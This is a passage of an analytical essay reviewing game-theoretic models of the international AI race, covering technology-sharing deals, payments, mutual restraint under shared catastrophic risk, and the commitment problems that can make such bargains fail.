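| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 |

At a gap of 1, the leader would gladly share, but the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. At a gap of 2, both prefer the deal. At a gap of 3 or more, the laggard badly wants the deal, but the leader no longer does because it is likely to win anyway.

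The deal at a gap of 2 is also rather fragile, because the leader gains only 0.8 by sharing, and a modest change in its estimate of the laggard's abilities could make it decide not to share.

### How higher stakes can help

Stafford and Trager next lower κ, the penalty for losing, from 4 to 1 and leave everything else the same. No deal is then possible at any gap. The laggard would accept even if it were only one unit behind, but the leader refuses because losing is now tolerable, and it would rather accept a small chance of losing than give away its discoveries. At a gap of 1, the leader gets 27.9 by withholding and 26.8 by sharing.

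Higher stakes make the leader willing to give up more for certainty, but they also make the laggard less willing to concede. In the model, this moves the range of workable gaps outward, so raising the stakes can make a deal possible between distant rivals and prevent one between close rivals. If κ is 10, with the other numbers unchanged, deals exist at gaps of 3 and 4, but a laggard two units behind now prefers to race.

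(At the other end, a κ of 2 permits a deal at a gap of 1. Stafford and Trager warn that deals between such close rivals may be an artefact of counting knowledge in whole units. With a continuous measure, there might always be some gaps close to zero at which the laggard would refuse.)

High stakes are not enough either. Stafford and Trager's conditions for the Goldilocks effect also require that discoveries come often enough, that each has a low enough chance of being the breakthrough, and that α lies in a middle range. If ordinary advances are too valuable, both states are so tempted to defect that no gap suits them both. Stafford and Trager derive these conditions partly by numerical computation, so the conditions show where deals can exist but don't prove the exact limits.

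### Why payments in money can unravel

The leader could pay the laggard money to stop racing. A laggard paid a lump sum could take it and keep racing. A stream of payments avoids this, but the leader continues to make discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap widens. As the laggard falls further behind, it becomes less of a threat, and the most the leader would pay it declines.

Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was ten units behind. The leader would then stop paying, since the laggard would stay out without being paid. When the gap is nine, the laggard knows that the next discovery will end its income. If discoveries come quickly, it does better to start racing now, while it still has some chance of winning. The leader can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay at nine, and the laggard then faces the same problem at eight. By this reasoning, repeated for each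 smaller gap, the deal collapses before the first payment.

Shared technology prevents the collapse because it keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. The laggard can hurt the leader as much by returning to the race in the hundredth round as in the first, so the leader has the same reason to keep sharing. In effect, part of what the laggard receives is the continuing ability to punish the leader.

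For the same reason, how the leader shares its technology matters. Stafford and Trager mention access to the leader's systems as an alternative to sharing knowledge. Access might give the laggard the economic benefit of a new system, but the laggard's own knowledge would still fall behind. An access deal would therefore probably be vulnerable to the same unravelling as a cash deal, even though it looks like a technology deal.

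Technology deals succeed where money deals fail mainly when ordinary discoveries come rapidly and transformative AI is far off. Under a money deal, rapid discoveries widen the gap quickly, so the laggard can predict fairly confidently when its payments will stop. Under a technology deal, discoveries do not change the gap, and the leader will keep supplying knowledge for a long time because the breakthrough is distant. If discoveries are rare, a money deal can survive, because even a leader one step from cutting off its rival is likely to keep paying for many more rounds.

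Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works. They don't explain these at length, but the payoffs suggest one reason. In the earlier case with an α of 0.9, if the laggard is hopelessly far behind, one round of research is worth about 2.2 to it and lowers the leader's payoff by about 3.7, partly through accidents and partly through lost advantage. A payment of 3 per round leaves both better off. If the leader stopped paying, it would save 3 once but lose about 0.7 in each later round of racing, or about 7 in total, so it keeps paying.

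The technology deal fails at that gap, even though its average cost is also about 3 per round. A unit of knowledge gives the laggard a permanent income worth 8.6 in total, and the leader cannot take it back. The leader would have to give up the full 8.6 at once to avoid a race that would cost it only 6.4. Money can be paid in smaller instalments, so there is less to gain by breaking the deal at any point.

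Stafford and Trager note another advantage of money. As the gap widens, an unexpected event becomes less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race. Under a technology deal, the laggard can still threaten to race, so the danger of a renewed race remains. That threat makes the leader's promise credible, but it also means that a misunderstanding in a late round can do as much harm as one at the beginning.

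### Deals without full inspection

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two extensions. In each, one state cannot monitor the other at all.

In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. The gap therefore never grows beyond its starting size, and with luck the laggard may reach transformative AI first. But it has to pay for the research, and it can't profit from its secret discoveries without revealing them. If it causes an accident, the leader realises what it has been doing and ends the deal.

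For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader anticipates this and never agrees to share. For others, secret research isn't worthwhile and the deal holds without any inspection of the laggard. This happens, for example, when the breakthrough is likely to take many rounds or when accidents are very likely or very harmful. Some laggards would comply even without the fear of exposure. If secret research could never cause an accident, they would still rather use the leader's knowledge for free than pay for their own research.

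In the other extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it cannot demand a unit after each one. Instead, the leader must hand over a unit every *K* rounds. A run of good luck for the leader widens the gap between them, and a run of bad luck can close it completely. If the gap closes, the leader has nothing to share when the next transfer is due, and the laggard goes back to racing because it cannot distinguish bad luck from cheating.

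With the earlier case's 40 percent chance of discovery each round and a transfer every three rounds, the leader would find nothing in about 22 percent of the intervals between transfers. Even so, Stafford and Trager find that such deals exist if the probability and benefit of each discovery are in a middle range and each one is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

These extensions show that perfect monitoring is not always necessary. But in each one, only one side can hide its behaviour, whereas two rival governments would both have secrets. Stafford and Trager expect that real deals will often need some way to detect cheating, at least on a large scale. They think large-scale cheating would be hard to conceal because outsiders would notice the hiring and buying it would require.

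Fudenberg and Koh find secrecy more harmful. In one version of their game, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed period until the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks an agreement to go slowly can build a lead during that period before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if this period is short enough. Secrecy may do more harm in their model partly because the firms exchange no technology, so a firm caught cheating doesn't lose a valuable supply of knowledge.

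Stafford and Trager also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the value of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Stafford and Trager argue that this result depends on each team knowing exactly what it must do to win and on a tiny advantage being decisive. Nobody yet knows which steps lead to transformative AI. If states don't know what it takes to win and can respond to each other over time, information also helps them detect violations so they can punish them, a benefit that a one-shot model leaves out.

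### When old knowledge speeds up new research

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard's chance of a discovery is always ν, however much knowledge it has received. This assumption is doubtful for AI, because advanced systems can help develop their successors. If the leader shares a system that is good at writing software or designing experiments, the laggard may become a faster competitor even though it is no closer to the leader in knowledge.

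Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this effect. In the model, research becomes more productive as the researcher's AI improves. The same computing power becomes ten times as productive between the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The amount of computing power also doubles every six months. Gan takes the main figures from a published scenario and assumes others, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any country.

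In that scenario the follower starts six months behind. If both sides pause and the follower secretly resumes work at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes after two years, it needs only 5.7 months to close the same gap in capability, because its stock of chips has grown. Stafford and Trager's leader doesn't pause, but a laggard that holds back for years could still build up computing power in the same way. It could then be close enough to race, even if it was far enough behind to accept the deal at first and the leader has kept transferring exactly the agreed amount.

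### When knowledge spreads without a deal

The leader must also be able to withhold the technology it is selling. Gan assumes that the follower learns from the leader's work without permission, and that this accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Anthropic similarly claims that evasion of export controls and "distillation attacks" have allowed Chinese developers to stay close behind the American frontier. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with those developers and is arguing for tighter controls.

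Leaks make older knowledge less valuable in a deal, since the laggard will not give up much for something it can get anyway. But leaks may make money deals more reliable. These deals break down because the laggard falls steadily further behind. A laggard that keeps learning from the leader through leaks does not fall behind indefinitely, so it remains a threat even without official transfers, and the leader still has reason to pay it.

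### Measuring what changes hands

A real agreement would also need a way to count units of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could disclose all its research up to a certain date, or reveal particular milestones on a schedule. A rule based on dates is simple, but it holds the gap constant in months, which is the wrong unit if progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, the first three months of the 18-month period produce about 4 percent of the total advance in capability, and the last three produce about half. A leader that always shared research more than three months old would share nearly everything at first but end up far ahead. Along the way, the gap might pass through the range in which both sides want a deal.

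Sharing nearly all research at once would remove the need to count what each side hands over. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* discusses such a proposal in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. Researchers on both sides could see almost any code, design or experimental result, but model weights would stay secure. Outside scientists could then notice dangerous practices that nobody had thought to ask about. The post supports the idea but acknowledges that it would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead.

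Total transparency differs from the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader shares only older knowledge and the laggard concedes because it remains far enough behind. Once the leader has shared everything, it has no older knowledge left to offer and the laggard is too close to concede, so limits on both countries' research have to prevent the race instead. Intellectual property is a problem for both deals. The model applies to private research if a government can control access to it, but much of what an American government would give away belongs to companies that would want compensation.

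### Whether the threat to race is credible

Accidents in Stafford and Trager's model are harmful but never fatal, so both states can carry out the threat to race for as long as necessary. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. They find that the threat of permanent racing can sustain restraint if both firms earn more by holding back than by racing and the danger is low enough for racing to remain a credible response.

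A paid bargain may be harder to sustain when the danger is highest. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard might otherwise race, but if racing would be suicidal, the leader may doubt that the laggard would do it. The threat to race forever after a breach is also less credible if both states expect to make a new deal, which would leave them both better off than racing would.

### More than two contestants

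In a race between two states, a deal with the laggard leaves the leader without competition. With a third state, the leader may have to make a separate deal with each rival, and a technology package that suits one may not suit the other. In the numerical case, a leader with rivals one and three units behind could not reach an agreement with either, because the nearer rival would refuse to stop and the leader would not want to pay the more distant one. Shared knowledge could also pass from a country that accepts a deal to one that doesn't.

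Stafford and Trager leave cases with more players to later work. They also point out that their model counts only the welfare of the states in the race. If the technology is dangerous enough, outsiders might be better off with a complete ban than with a deal that lets the leader continue. They could also lose from an agreement that delays a very beneficial technology.

### Whether the laggard would accept defeat

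The hardest condition for a government to accept is that the leader will win. In the numerical example, the breakthrough arrives after 25 rounds on average, and the laggard then loses 4 per round for as long as payoffs continue. The laggard agrees because it expects racing to be worse. To reach that conclusion, it must judge its chances realistically and believe that the winner will do no more harm to a cooperative loser than to a defeated competitor.

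In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a related objection to Plan A. Two governments can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who gets access to frontier research and how to divide the gains after a slowdown. Stafford and Trager's bargain settles all three in advance, mostly in the leader's favour.

Some evidence suggests that China values the ordinary benefits of AI highly. A JPMorganChase report describes China's strategy as increasingly centred on deployment at scale, and the American strategy as focused on the most capable models. A country with China's priorities might find a reliable supply of slightly older technology attractive. But the report also calls China competitive in models and presents deployment as a different way to win, which doesn't suggest that China would be content to lose.

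A deal also becomes harder if one side fears losing more than the other, a case the model excludes by giving both the same κ. Suppose that losing would lower the leader's payoff by 4 per round and the laggard's by 10, perhaps because the laggard expects to lose its independence as well as income. The leader then shares only if the gap is 2 or less, and the laggard accepts only if it is 3 or more, so no gap satisfies both.

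The leader may see a better use for its advantage than selling part of it. Anthropic urges the United States and its allies to act now to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and says such a lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. In Stafford and Trager's Goldilocks cases, a larger lead makes the laggard more willing to accept a deal, but if the lead grows too large, the leader no longer has a reason to offer one.

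## The case that shared danger makes restraint worthwhile without payment

The deals described so far compensate contestants for the sacrifice of holding back. But if a race is dangerous enough, each contestant may prefer to hold back for its own sake, provided its rival does too. It then needs assurance that it won't be the only one to stop, rather than money or technology.

### Why winning might not be worth the race

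*The Manhattan Trap* reaches this conclusion from assumptions that supporters of racing already make. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect racing to endanger even the winner.

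One danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories first. The United States could avoid this risk only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. But well-informed states would understand the stakes, a project of the necessary size would be hard to hide, and in the third case the United States might lose the race.

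Another danger is loss of control. Superintelligence would be decisive only if its capabilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and developers are most likely to lose control during such fast growth. Even a controllable system would give whoever ran it a degree of domestic power that Katzke and Futerman think is probably incompatible with liberal democracy.

Proponents of this case conclude that rational states face a trust dilemma. However, the assumption that AI would give the winner a decisive military advantage makes both racing and falling behind more dangerous, and it doesn't establish which danger is greater.

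Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They think supporters of racing overrate the lone racer's outcome, because racing adds to several catastrophic risks and the first state to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. If the lone racer's payoff falls below 3, the game becomes a trust dilemma.

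If a rival races, racing is still the best reply, because its payoff is 2 and the payoff from restraint is 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a state might be justified in racing if its rival were certain to race. They consider such certainty implausible and add that a state can influence its rival's choice. Starting to race makes a rival more likely to race, whereas offers of cooperation, and perhaps careful deterrence, make it less likely to.

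### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to race or pause. They calculate how much a state must fear catastrophe before it prefers to pause.

If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the first-mover advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, whichever of them caused it, and *C* can be greater than 1. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused has no chance of causing one.

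Two more quantities determine who wins. One is the leader's capability lead, Δ. The other is technological uncertainty, σ, which reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by $e^{B}$, where $B = (1-s)/\sigma$ and *s*, the racer's safety level, is 0.85.

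Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,Q - 1,$$

and it will pause even against a rival that races if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,Q - 1.$$

In a race where *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5. If the two states are equally capable, *Q* is 0.5 for both, and the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If one state leads by 0.2, it has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader then pauses at any value of *C* if the laggard pauses, and at a *C* of 1.35 or more if the laggard races. The laggard's thresholds are 3.56 and 16.4.

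These thresholds produce four regions:

| Outcome | Equal capabilities | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Each pauses only if it trusts the other to | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 3.56 |

Between equally matched states, a pause becomes possible once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Unless the catastrophe is almost nine times as bad, though, the pause also requires each state to trust the other. Trust matters only between close rivals, which with these numbers means a lead of no more than about 0.13.

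Greater uncertainty favours restraint, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. Doubling the uncertainty (σ) to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equally matched competitors from 1.59 to 0.76 and from 8.86 to 2.16.

A "pause" in this model is milder than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues discuss, because one state still eventually wins even when both pause. The model therefore more closely represents a choice between careful and careless development, and it may understate what a state gives up by agreeing to a real ban.

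### Where a payment would help

Roussel and colleagues don't include payments, so what follows is an inference from their formulas. Where both states already prefer to pause, no payment is needed. Where both would otherwise race, a payment has to change their incentives, as in the RAND model. For example, if equal rivals face a *C* of 1, an agreement that the winner will give the loser about 14 percent of the prize is enough to make mutual restraint stable, though mutual racing remains stable too.

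When the outcome depends on trust, no payment is strictly necessary, but a small one can make up for a lack of trust. With equal rivals and a *C* of 2, a state does best to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 57 percent if the winner has promised to hand over 10 percent of the prize. Greater danger also lowers the threshold, to 48 percent at a *C* of 3 with no transfer.

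A payment may matter most where only the laggard wants to race. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is 2. The leader pauses and the laggard races, giving them expected payoffs of 0.51 and 0.21 respectively. If both paused, they would get 0.88 and 0.12. The laggard would lose 0.09 by pausing and the leader would gain 0.37, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

Such a payment requires the leader to know whether the laggard has paused. If it can't tell, the leader can instead promise the laggard a share of the prize. This costs the leader more, because the laggard also collects the share if it races and loses. The share must be at least 34 percent, but at 35 percent the leader still expects 0.57 and the laggard 0.43, so both gain. This again assumes that the winner can hand over that much of the prize.

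### Restraint that enforces itself

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms can hold back for years without a treaty or side payments. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's.

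In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is below this amount, they would rather race together than pace together, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. A firm whose rival always races can still avoid danger for a while by keeping level with safety research, but only if it is ahead, and doing so slows its growth by (1 − *g*)α. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader will slow down even against a racer, so permanent mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. If λ is between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both possible.

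If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, which makes pacing easier to sustain. This result depends on safety research advancing at the same speed whatever the firms do. Some supporters of racing argue that alignment research, the study of how to make AI act as people intend, needs more capable systems to work on. If they are right, pacing would also slow safety research and so achieve less.

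When one firm starts ahead, in the pacing equilibrium it waits for the laggard to catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. Giving up its lead resembles a payment in kind, although the leader transfers nothing to the laggard. The leader waits only if safety research isn't too far behind, because it would rather keep racing and accept the danger than wait too long.

Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, both firms do even better by taking turns to develop than by steady pacing. Each lets the other move ahead for a time because it expects the same favour later. Taking turns is riskier, though, because the firm whose turn it is runs ahead of safety research.

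A firm has more incentive to break away when its rival takes longer to see its new capabilities. In the example above, suppose λ is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. Pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm, relative to its current profit. A firm that races gets 0.34 if its rival responds immediately and 0.42 if its rival never responds. Pacing is stable only if the lag is at most about 0.6 units of time. By then, a firm that broke away would have a lead large enough to raise its profit about 36 percent above what it would earn if its rival had kept up.

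In this example, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag when the risk level is above 1. But with a lag, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, so danger alone doesn't guarantee that firms will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms might benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release.

### Why firms that want to stop may keep going

A firm may also be unsure whether its rival will ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem in a related game in which each firm develops its technology until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

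If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a definite limit. Suppose both have reached the point where the danger to a firm from a little more progress would outweigh the added profit, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither needs a payment to stop.

Firms may still reach a very dangerous level of risk before they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, two firms split a market according to how far each has advanced, and they may continue until the risk of disaster reaches 0.8 per unit of time. If they split the market evenly whoever is ahead, they stop at 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh don't present this as a case for sharing the winnings, but it suggests that sharing can make firms stop sooner even when they would eventually have stopped without it.

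The race may never end if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. In another example, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit, and racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times. Even so, if a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. A firm that stopped first would fall behind and remain in danger until its rival noticed.

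The paper then adds the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If news takes 2 units of time on average and a firm thinks its rival is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as this probability rises. If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

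These trust requirements are low because the example makes stopping together much better than racing. They give some support to the view that shared danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile. But a payment would not restrain a rival that would never stop, and suspecting a rival of being like this could prevent an agreement that both sides want.

Faster news about a rival doesn't always help either. It makes a firm more willing to stop first, since its rival will soon respond, but it also means the firm loses less by racing until the rival has visibly stopped. If a firm thinks its rival is 8 percent likely to be rational, cutting the average delay from 3 units of time to 1 removes the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Cutting the delay below about 0.6 restores that equilibrium.

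Shared danger encourages restraint only to the extent that restraint reduces the danger. More danger can prolong the race if it persists after both firms have stopped, perhaps because the systems they have built remain hazardous. Stopping then prevents only the additional risk from further progress. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they care less about adding to that risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect.

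### Why the danger might cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the danger makes no difference once a race is under way. Two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI of value *V*. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, each state loses *D*, including the one that waited. If it goes well, the second mover gets a share *S* of the value. The first mover can expect

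$$(1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I,$$

and the second mover can expect

$$S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is above

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and the second mover gets nothing. A state then prefers to go first once *V* exceeds 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower limit stays at 12.5. More danger therefore widens the range in which states rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

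Giving the second mover a share of the prize raises the lower limit on *V*. Because a catastrophe hurts both states, deploying is in their combined interest only when *V* is above 62.5, and a 40 percent share raises the limit to that level. With a *D* of 1,000, the necessary share is 49 percent, and it approaches half as the danger grows. In this model, therefore, shared danger is a reason to share the prize almost equally and doesn't replace payment.

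The conclusion depends on what the rival does if a state waits. When *V* is 30 and *D* is 100, which is inside the suicide region, deploying first is worth −6 and coming second is worth −20, so a state would rather go first than second. If neither deploys, each gets 0, which is better than both. Going first is therefore the best choice only if the rival would otherwise deploy. This is the same problem as in a trust dilemma, and reliable assurance that the rival will wait could solve it without any payment.

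Tan acknowledges starting the analysis with the race already under way and treating the rival's acceleration as the default. That may be realistic late in a race, but the danger doesn't cancel out earlier on, or where a leader can reduce it for everyone by slowing down. A prize-sharing deal would still be useful late in the race because it makes coming second less frightening when assurance has failed. With a *V* of 30, a share of about 30 percent is enough to remove the advantage of going first.

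### When the contestants disagree about the danger

All these arguments are weaker if the contestants don't agree on how dangerous the race is. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs to later work, but survey data they cite from more than 2,700 researchers suggest that such differences are likely. Between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, so about half or more thought the chance was lower.

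In their model, one sceptical state can be enough to start a race. Suppose two equally capable states disagree about *C*, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. One puts it at 5 and the other at 1. The sceptical state will race whatever the other does, because its *C* is below 1.59. The worried state would pause if the other did, but it will race if the other races, because its *C* is below 8.86, so both end up racing.

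One reply draws on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of risks, which includes takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI that does what its owner wants, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, and a series of disruptions that ends in collapse. These risks rest on different assumptions, so a government that rejects one has little reason to reject the others. For example, if each of the five had an independent 4 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18 percent. A government that dismissed AI takeover completely would still put the chance at about 15 percent. Two governments could therefore agree to slow down even if they feared different risks.

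Another reply is that beliefs are changing. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This shows that concern has spread, but a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so signing is weak evidence that it fears catastrophe more than losing the race.

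Greater concern can also make a race worse if each side thinks it is the safer developer. In Tan's model, a state with this belief has an extra reason to go first, equal to *D* times the difference it sees between the two sides' chances of deploying safely. If *D* is 100 and each state thinks itself 5 percentage points safer than its rival, the value at which it prefers to go first falls from 12.5 to about 6, and a higher *D* lowers this threshold further. Leaders who sincerely fear AI may therefore race because of that fear. Money would do little to change this, but sharing safety techniques might, because it would make a rival's victory look less dangerous.

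Disagreement can also create room for a payment. In the example with equal rivals, the worried state would gain about 0.83 by moving from a mutual race to a mutual pause. The sceptic also prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, but it would gain 0.07 more than the pause offers by racing alone. The worried state could easily afford to pay the sceptic that much to hold back, if it could verify the pause. But a government can't observe what its rival really believes, so once payment is on offer, a government that is privately afraid has a reason to appear unconcerned.

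## The case that rivals cannot be bought off

Two governments could understand each other's fears perfectly and still fail to make a deal. A deal has to hold until both sides have done what they promised, and in the meantime the race changes the balance of power between them. Sceptics argue that the side that pulls ahead will no longer need to keep its word. Its rival can foresee this and so keeps racing, even though both would be better off with a deal that both kept.

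### Why states fight when a settlement would suit both

The argument comes from the study of war. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both should always prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. Leaders may exaggerate their strength or resolve to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. But even leaders who know everything about each other can face the commitment problem, which is that nobody can hold them to a settlement.

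Fearon's simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they both live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. Fear of retaliation often keeps people honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. The deals described by Stafford and Trager and by Fudenberg and Koh also rely on retaliation, which doesn't protect against a breach that wins the race immediately.

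More often, the trouble comes from one state growing stronger. In 1914, Austrian and German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not press its advantage in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that such a promise was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder without provoking a war, and so it would have. In this account, a declining state need not expect an attack or think its rival especially greedy. What it fears is the peace it will have to accept later. (Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.)

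Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large a shift in power has to be before it ruins a bargain. Suppose two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 a year. A war would give the whole flow to the winner but destroy a share *d* of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability *q*, and its rival's chance is about to rise by Δ. If the declining state fights now, it can expect *q*(1 − *d*) a year. If it waits, its rival will demand as much as it could then get by fighting, which is (1 − *q* + Δ)(1 − *d*), and the declining state keeps the rest. If both states care enough about the future, fighting now is better when

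$$q(1-d) > 1 - (1-q+\Delta)(1-d),$$

which simplifies to

$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

If war would destroy 20 percent of the benefits, a shift in the odds of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one. Whether war occurs depends on how far the odds move compared with how much peace would save, not on the declining state's present strength, *q*.

Powell's formula also implies that if fighting destroys at least half the benefits, no shift in the odds is large enough to cause a war, since even a state certain to win would rather leave its rival a good deal than fight. This may not rule out a war over AI, even if fighting now would be very destructive, because the formula assumes that fighting destroys as much after the shift as before it. Decisive AI could let a state conquer its rival later with little destruction.

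Suppose a laggard has a 30 percent chance of winning a conflict today, and the conflict would destroy half the benefits. By fighting now, it can expect 0.15 a year. If it waits until the leader is certain to win, the leader will leave it 0.5 a year if a conflict would still destroy half the benefits, but only 0.05 if a conflict would destroy just 5 percent. In the second case, the laggard does better to fight now.

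*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, especially because of the commitment problem. But a laggard that distrusts the leader's promises can also keep racing, which is less drastic than going to war.

### A promise that fails in both directions

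An invented example with two periods shows why. In the first period, a leader and a laggard decide whether to race. In the second, the winner holds a prize worth 100. If both race, the laggard has a 30 percent chance of winning, and each side loses 10 to spending and accidents. The leader can therefore expect 60 and the laggard 20. If the laggard steps aside, the leader wins for certain and neither side loses the 10. The laggard would step aside for anything above 20, and the leader would pay anything below 40, so they might agree on 30.

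The leader's payment is due in the second period, after it has won. If the leader refuses to pay, the laggard can retaliate with sanctions, sabotage or the seizure of property. If the leader would lose 35 from the retaliation, it pays the 30. But if its new AI lets it defeat most of these measures and reduce its loss to 5, it will pay no more than 5. The laggard can foresee this in the first period, so it races.

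The leader could also offer something in the first period. If it has 10 to spare and can credibly promise 5 for later, its offer totals 15, which is still less than 20. Powell's general result has the same form. A rising state can offer everything it has today, plus whatever part of the future it could not take by force. If that total is less than its rival can secure by fighting, the bargain fails.

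Suppose instead that the leader borrows enough to pay the full 30 in advance. The laggard now keeps the money whatever it does next. It can expect another 20 by racing and at most another 5 by stepping aside, so it races. The leader foresees that it would end up with 30 instead of the 60 it could have without a deal, so it doesn't pay.

The sceptics' argument is weaker when the laggard is unlikely to win. If its chance of winning were below 15 percent, racing would be worth less than 5 to it, and even the small concession it could extract from an all-powerful winner would be enough to buy it off. The commitment problem therefore matters most between fairly close rivals, whose race is also the most dangerous.

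### Small steps, charters and deposits

A remedy for the original example must make the winner lose more than 20 for breaking its promise, and must do so after it has won. It must also stop the laggard from taking the payment and racing anyway.

Paying in small steps, as with the instalments of money in Stafford and Trager's model, leaves each side little to gain by cheating at any one point. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's that supports this approach. Two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger, so each concession leads to a demand for another. But they never fight if each transfer is small enough to change the odds of victory only slightly. The stronger state takes the land gradually, each time taking the most the weaker state will give up without a fight. Peace lasts, although the weaker state may gain little from it.

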